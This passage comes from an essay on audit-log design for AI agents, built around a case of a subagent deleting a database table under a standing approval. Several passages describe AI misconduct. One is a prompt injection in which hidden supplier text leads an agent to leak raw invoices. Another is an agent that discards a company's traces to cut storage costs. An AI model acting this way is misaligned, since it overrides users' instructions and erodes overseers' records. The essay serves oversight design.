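| Reason | Why the change happened, or "not known" | Autopilot shut down before McGee's crash without giving a cause |
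| Times | When one party asked, and when control moved | Lena took over five seconds after her car's request |
| Acceptance | Whether the new holder accepted, refused or didn't answer | A trace can't show whether the file agent took on the coordinator's work, but a signed receipt could |
| Powers kept | Whether the old holder can still cancel the work or take it back | On flight 447, a pilot offered the controls and then took priority again |

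The action record has these:

| Field | What it holds | Case that shows the need |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Who asked for the work, with a link to their words | A trace without content loses the coordinator's paraphrase of Ana's request |
| Proposer | The agent or person that chose the action, and the agent's version | A trade report can omit the venue that S7 first chose |
| Approval | A person, a standing approval, an automated reviewer or nobody | For months, Claude Code's log didn't separate its reviewer from ordinary rules |
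| Grant | The rule, answer or policy that the approval relied on | Claude Code's "config" covers team rules, personal rules and company policy alike |
| Executor | The program that carried the action out | EU trade reports separate execution from the investment decision |
| Authority | Whose login or permissions it used | Kiro worked with an engineer's role that was broader than expected |
| Could have stopped it | Who had a working way to stop it, and for how long | Autopilot's shutdown left McGee 1.65 seconds |
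| Fingerprints | Hashes of the action approved and the action executed | A hook in Claude Code can rewrite a command while approving it |
| Outcome | Succeeded, failed or unknown | A lost reply can hide a completed order |

The last row comes from a proposal outside the nine cases. In *HGC*, Majid (2026) wants companies to be able to change AI providers without losing track of what they have approved. In one example, an agent sends a purchase order and the connection fails before the supplier's reply arrives. The supplier may already have the order, so if the log recorded the lost reply as a failure, a replacement agent might place the same order again.

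Majid also distinguishes a manager's approval of one order from a standing spending limit. If an agent changes the delivery address after the manager approves the order, the approval no longer covers it, and the two fingerprints in the action record would differ. When the approval comes from a standing rule, there is no approved action to fingerprint, and the empty field shows that nobody approved this exact command.

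A log entry of "nobody" also needs an explanation. The log described in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) records why the system let each action run without human involvement, sent it to an analyst or required a named person's approval. An investigator can then tell whether not asking anyone was a deliberate decision or the result of a missing check.

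Writing a standing approval gets a transition record, because it moves a decision from a person to a rule. The grant field can then hold that record's number. For handoffs, it is also useful to record both the authority one agent requested for another and the authority the system granted, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests. In its example, an agent asks the system to give another agent the right to make payments, and the system refuses because the first agent never had that right.

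Other proposals divide the material differently. Majid uses five linked records, including separate ones for the decision and the execution. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) lists four kinds as a minimum: changes in the agent's state, actions, decisions with escalations, and interactions with people. Separate records suit an approval that arrives days before the action. A missing approval is easier to notice in a combined record, because it leaves an empty field. However, the program has to write a combined record in stages, entering the approval before the action and the outcome afterwards.

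The agent shouldn't write either record about itself. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) assigns that job to the system that monitors the agent. This works only if every action passes through that system. Where several companies' agents work together, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping the records consistent.

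### The records for Ana's table

Ana's case needs three transition records:

| Field | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 September, 10:15 | 1 December, 15:40:03 | 1 December, 15:41:10 |
| Scope | Whether the team's agents may run database commands | The clean-up job | The database part of the job |
| Old holder | Whoever is using the agent | Ana | Coordinating agent |
| New holder | A rule that always says yes | Coordinating agent | Database subagent |
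| Trigger | Ben saved the shared settings | Ana sent her request | The coordinator started the subagent |
| Reason | "Saves time while I set up test tables" | Ana wanted old customer records cleaned up | The work needed database access |
| Acceptance | Ana trusted the shared folder on 20 October | Yes | Yes |
| Powers kept | Anyone who can edit the settings can remove the rule | Ana can stop the job | The coordinator can cancel the subagent |

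The deletion has one action record, A1:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time | 1 December, 15:42:00 |
| Goal | Ana, with a link to her request |
| Proposer | Database subagent, version 2.1.0 |
| Approval | Standing approval |
| Grant | T1 |
| Executor | The subagent sent the command and the database server ran it |
| Authority | Ana's login |
| Could have stopped it | Ana and the coordinator, but neither saw the command, and it ran within a second |
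| Approved action | None (the rule covers every database command) |
| Executed action | Hash of the command that deleted "customers_old" |
| Outcome | Succeeded |

An investigator can now answer the five questions.

1. Who set the goal? Ana did, and A1 links to her exact words.
2. Who chose the action? The database subagent, which had been making the decisions about the database since 15:41:10, according to T3.
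3. Who approved it? Ben, three months earlier. A1 points to T1, which names him and gives his reason. Ana had accepted the shared folder as a whole, but nobody approved this particular deletion.
4. Who or what executed it? The subagent and the database server, using Ana's login.
5. Who could have stopped it? Ana and the coordinator had the means but no warning and almost no time. Ben could have prevented it with a narrower rule, since T1 shows that he let agents run any database command when he only needed test tables.

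If A1 had no grant field, it would still show "standing approval", but the investigator would lose the third answer. They could search the transition records for every rule in force at 15:42, and if only Ben's rule fitted, it would be a good guess. But if Ana's personal settings and an IT policy also allowed the command, the log couldn't show which of the three it ran under. The fifth answer would also be less complete, because the investigator wouldn't know whose rule should have been narrower.

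Nian and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let π be a policy that a program can check against a log *L*, such as "only the finance department may approve deleting its data". If π depends on a field that is missing from every relevant entry, then π(*L*) = ⊥, meaning that nobody can tell from the log whether the company complied. Adding other entries doesn't help, no matter how many. The proof is short and they don't present it as a deep result, but it is a good reason to choose fields by starting from the questions the log must answer.

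Many logs would have this gap from the start. The sample audit entry in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) records which agent called which, with what permissions and what result, but has no field for an approver or a grant.

### The cost of storage

Detailed agent logs can be very large. In *The Hidden Footprint*, Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026) measured a system that prepares supply-chain quotes. The median task left 715 kilobytes on disk, but one task in ten left more than 81 megabytes. At that system's average, 10,000 rounds of work would add about 560 gigabytes.

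As with automated cars, the information about control takes up very little of the total storage. At a generous two kilobytes per record, a job with 100 action records would take up 200 kilobytes, and 10,000 such jobs a day would take up about two gigabytes. Most of the storage goes to the content the records link to, such as requests, files and the agent's working notes, and much of that content is repeated. Yu and colleagues tested eight agent frameworks and found that one, LangGraph, stored each byte almost 13 times on average. When they kept each distinct piece only once, storage fell by a factor of between 4.8 and 32.7, and they could reconstruct the conversations as well as before. They call this a demonstration, not a finished storage system.

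A small log isn't necessarily efficient. SmolAgents, another of the eight frameworks, answered all the test questions but left nothing on disk for an investigator to read.

A company could also keep more detail about riskier actions. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) ties audit requirements to how much authority an agent has. A company might keep the full content for deletions, payments and messages to outsiders, and only the short record for file reads. It should still keep the short record, because a harmless-looking read may explain a later deletion. These records also need protection from automatic cost-cutting. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes an agent that responds to storage-cost alerts by discarding some of a company's traces.

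The delay is small. Nian and colleagues report that checking each tool call beforehand and writing a signed record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Their system recorded the immediate executor but not the whole chain of delegation, so the full design would probably add somewhat more delay.

### Surveillance of workers

A log of every request, approval and stop command also records what Ana and Ben do all day. Bussewitz (2026), in *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*, reports for the Associated Press that employers can now assemble "dossiers" on workers and use them for punishment. In one case, managers tracked the length of a pharmacist's appointments and told her to spend less time with patients. A manager who saw how long each approval took could similarly press staff to approve faster, which would undermine the oversight the log was meant to document.

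Data protection law restricts this kind of use. *Data protection and monitoring workers*, guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), counts tools that log how workers spend their time as monitoring. The ICO's *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers* requires employers who want to monitor emails or messages, which could include requests typed to an agent, to have a clear purpose, use proportionate means, notify staff and assess the risks to them beforehand.

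The French data protection authority, CNIL (2021), recommends keeping logs for six months to a year, separately from the main system, with access only for those who strictly need it. It also advises against copying the data that the system processes into the log. The two record types fit this advice fairly well because they hold links and hashes instead of customers' data. Keeping the logs that long would also meet the AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems.

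Standing approvals are harder to fit in. If Ben's rule stayed in force for two years, the company would have to keep T1 for longer than CNIL recommends, and a longer period needs a specific justification, according to Mondaq, a legal commentary site. The company could argue that the rule was still in force, but an expiry date would be better. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that every agent have a named owner, a one-line purpose and a date on which it stops unless someone renews it. If rules like Ben's expired after six months, each renewal would create a new record, and the company could delete the old one once that record's retention period had passed. Before renewing the rule, someone would also have to ask Ben whether he was still setting up test tables.

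Who can read the log matters as much as how long it is kept. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests giving users, developers, auditors and people affected by an action different views of the same record. An investigator looking into A1 would see Ben's name and the reason he gave, but the weekly report to Ben's manager would include neither. The company could also promise in writing never to use response times to assess staff. It could break that promise, so staff or their representatives should be able to see who has opened the log.

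### False precision

A log field that allows only one name can make a muddled situation look clear. On flight 447, the left-seat pilot had begun to lead while his colleague kept flying, so neither man's name alone would have been a full answer. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a different mixture, in which the person running the project left the coding and much of the technical review to agents but controlled what went into production and which lessons the agents kept. A log that recorded only who wrote each line would name an agent almost every time and miss the places where the person was in control.

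The design can avoid some of this by allowing several names in a field, each with the role that person or program played, and by accepting "not known" as an answer. It should also separate observations from conclusions. A program can record that Ana had a stop button, that it sent her no warning and that the command ran within a second. Whether she "could have stopped it" is a judgement based on those facts. An investigator who later reaches a different view should add it as a new entry that refers to the original, which is how *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* handles corrections.

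A harder problem is that an accurate action record can mislead when read on its own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and an action record for the email would show a proper approval by a named person.

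Action records therefore need one more field, which links to the earlier records that produced whatever the action used. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that keeps such links by tracking which files came from which. It detected 89.2 percent of 120 points at which an agent was about to break the user's instructions. When the history is incomplete, it reports "unknown" instead of treating the action as safe. For Ana's table, the links would lead to whatever the subagent had read before deciding that the table was unused. If they led only to the table's name, the investigator would know that the subagent had checked nothing else.

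### Blaming the approver

With this design, someone reading the log can get from the deletion to Ben's name in one click, even though Ben knew nothing about the deletion. A company could stop reading there and treat the log as proof of his guilt, making him the kind of scapegoat that Elish describes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users already bear almost all the burden of oversight and mostly lack the means to handle it. They also argue that extended use of AI weakens the attention and skills that oversight requires. A log of approvals could make this worse by recording the user's failure in detail but very little of the employer's part in it.

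Like Anthropic's paid testers, people at work approve things without considering them properly. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

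The best reply is to record the conditions of each approval along with the answer. Hossain and colleagues tested how much those conditions matter by asking 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time to decide |
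|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with related events linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

With only 20 people per screen, the difference between the last two rows could be chance. The much larger fall from 55 to 24 percent suggests that many bad approvals were partly caused by the screen. A log that recorded only "approved by a person" would make all four groups look equally careless.

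When a person approves an action, the record should therefore include what they saw, how long they had to answer, how long they took and how many requests they had already answered that day. *ANASSA* (2026) already includes the evidence a person viewed and the exact version of the plan they authorised. The time available matters separately from the time taken. The volunteers typically needed 16 seconds for even the shortest description, so the company could hardly blame someone for a hasty answer if the prompt expired after ten.

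The record should keep an image of the screen the approver saw, or enough information to recreate it. Otherwise, a company could bury a warning in forty lines of text and log that it had "informed" the approver. Surapani and colleagues list what a useful prompt contains, including the exact operation, the data involved, the sources that influenced the agent, and choices beyond yes and no, such as approving once or narrowing the scope. An investigator could compare the saved screen with that list, but couldn't tell whether anyone had read what was on it. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) acknowledges the same limit in its proposal for signed records of human decisions.

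Standing approvals need the same treatment, because Ben also made his decision at a screen. If the settings page had shown that his rule would cover every table, for every colleague, with no end date, and he had saved it anyway, he would have a lot to explain. If it had shown only a box for typing a rule, the explanation would have to come from whoever designed the page and whoever let one person change the whole team's settings without review.
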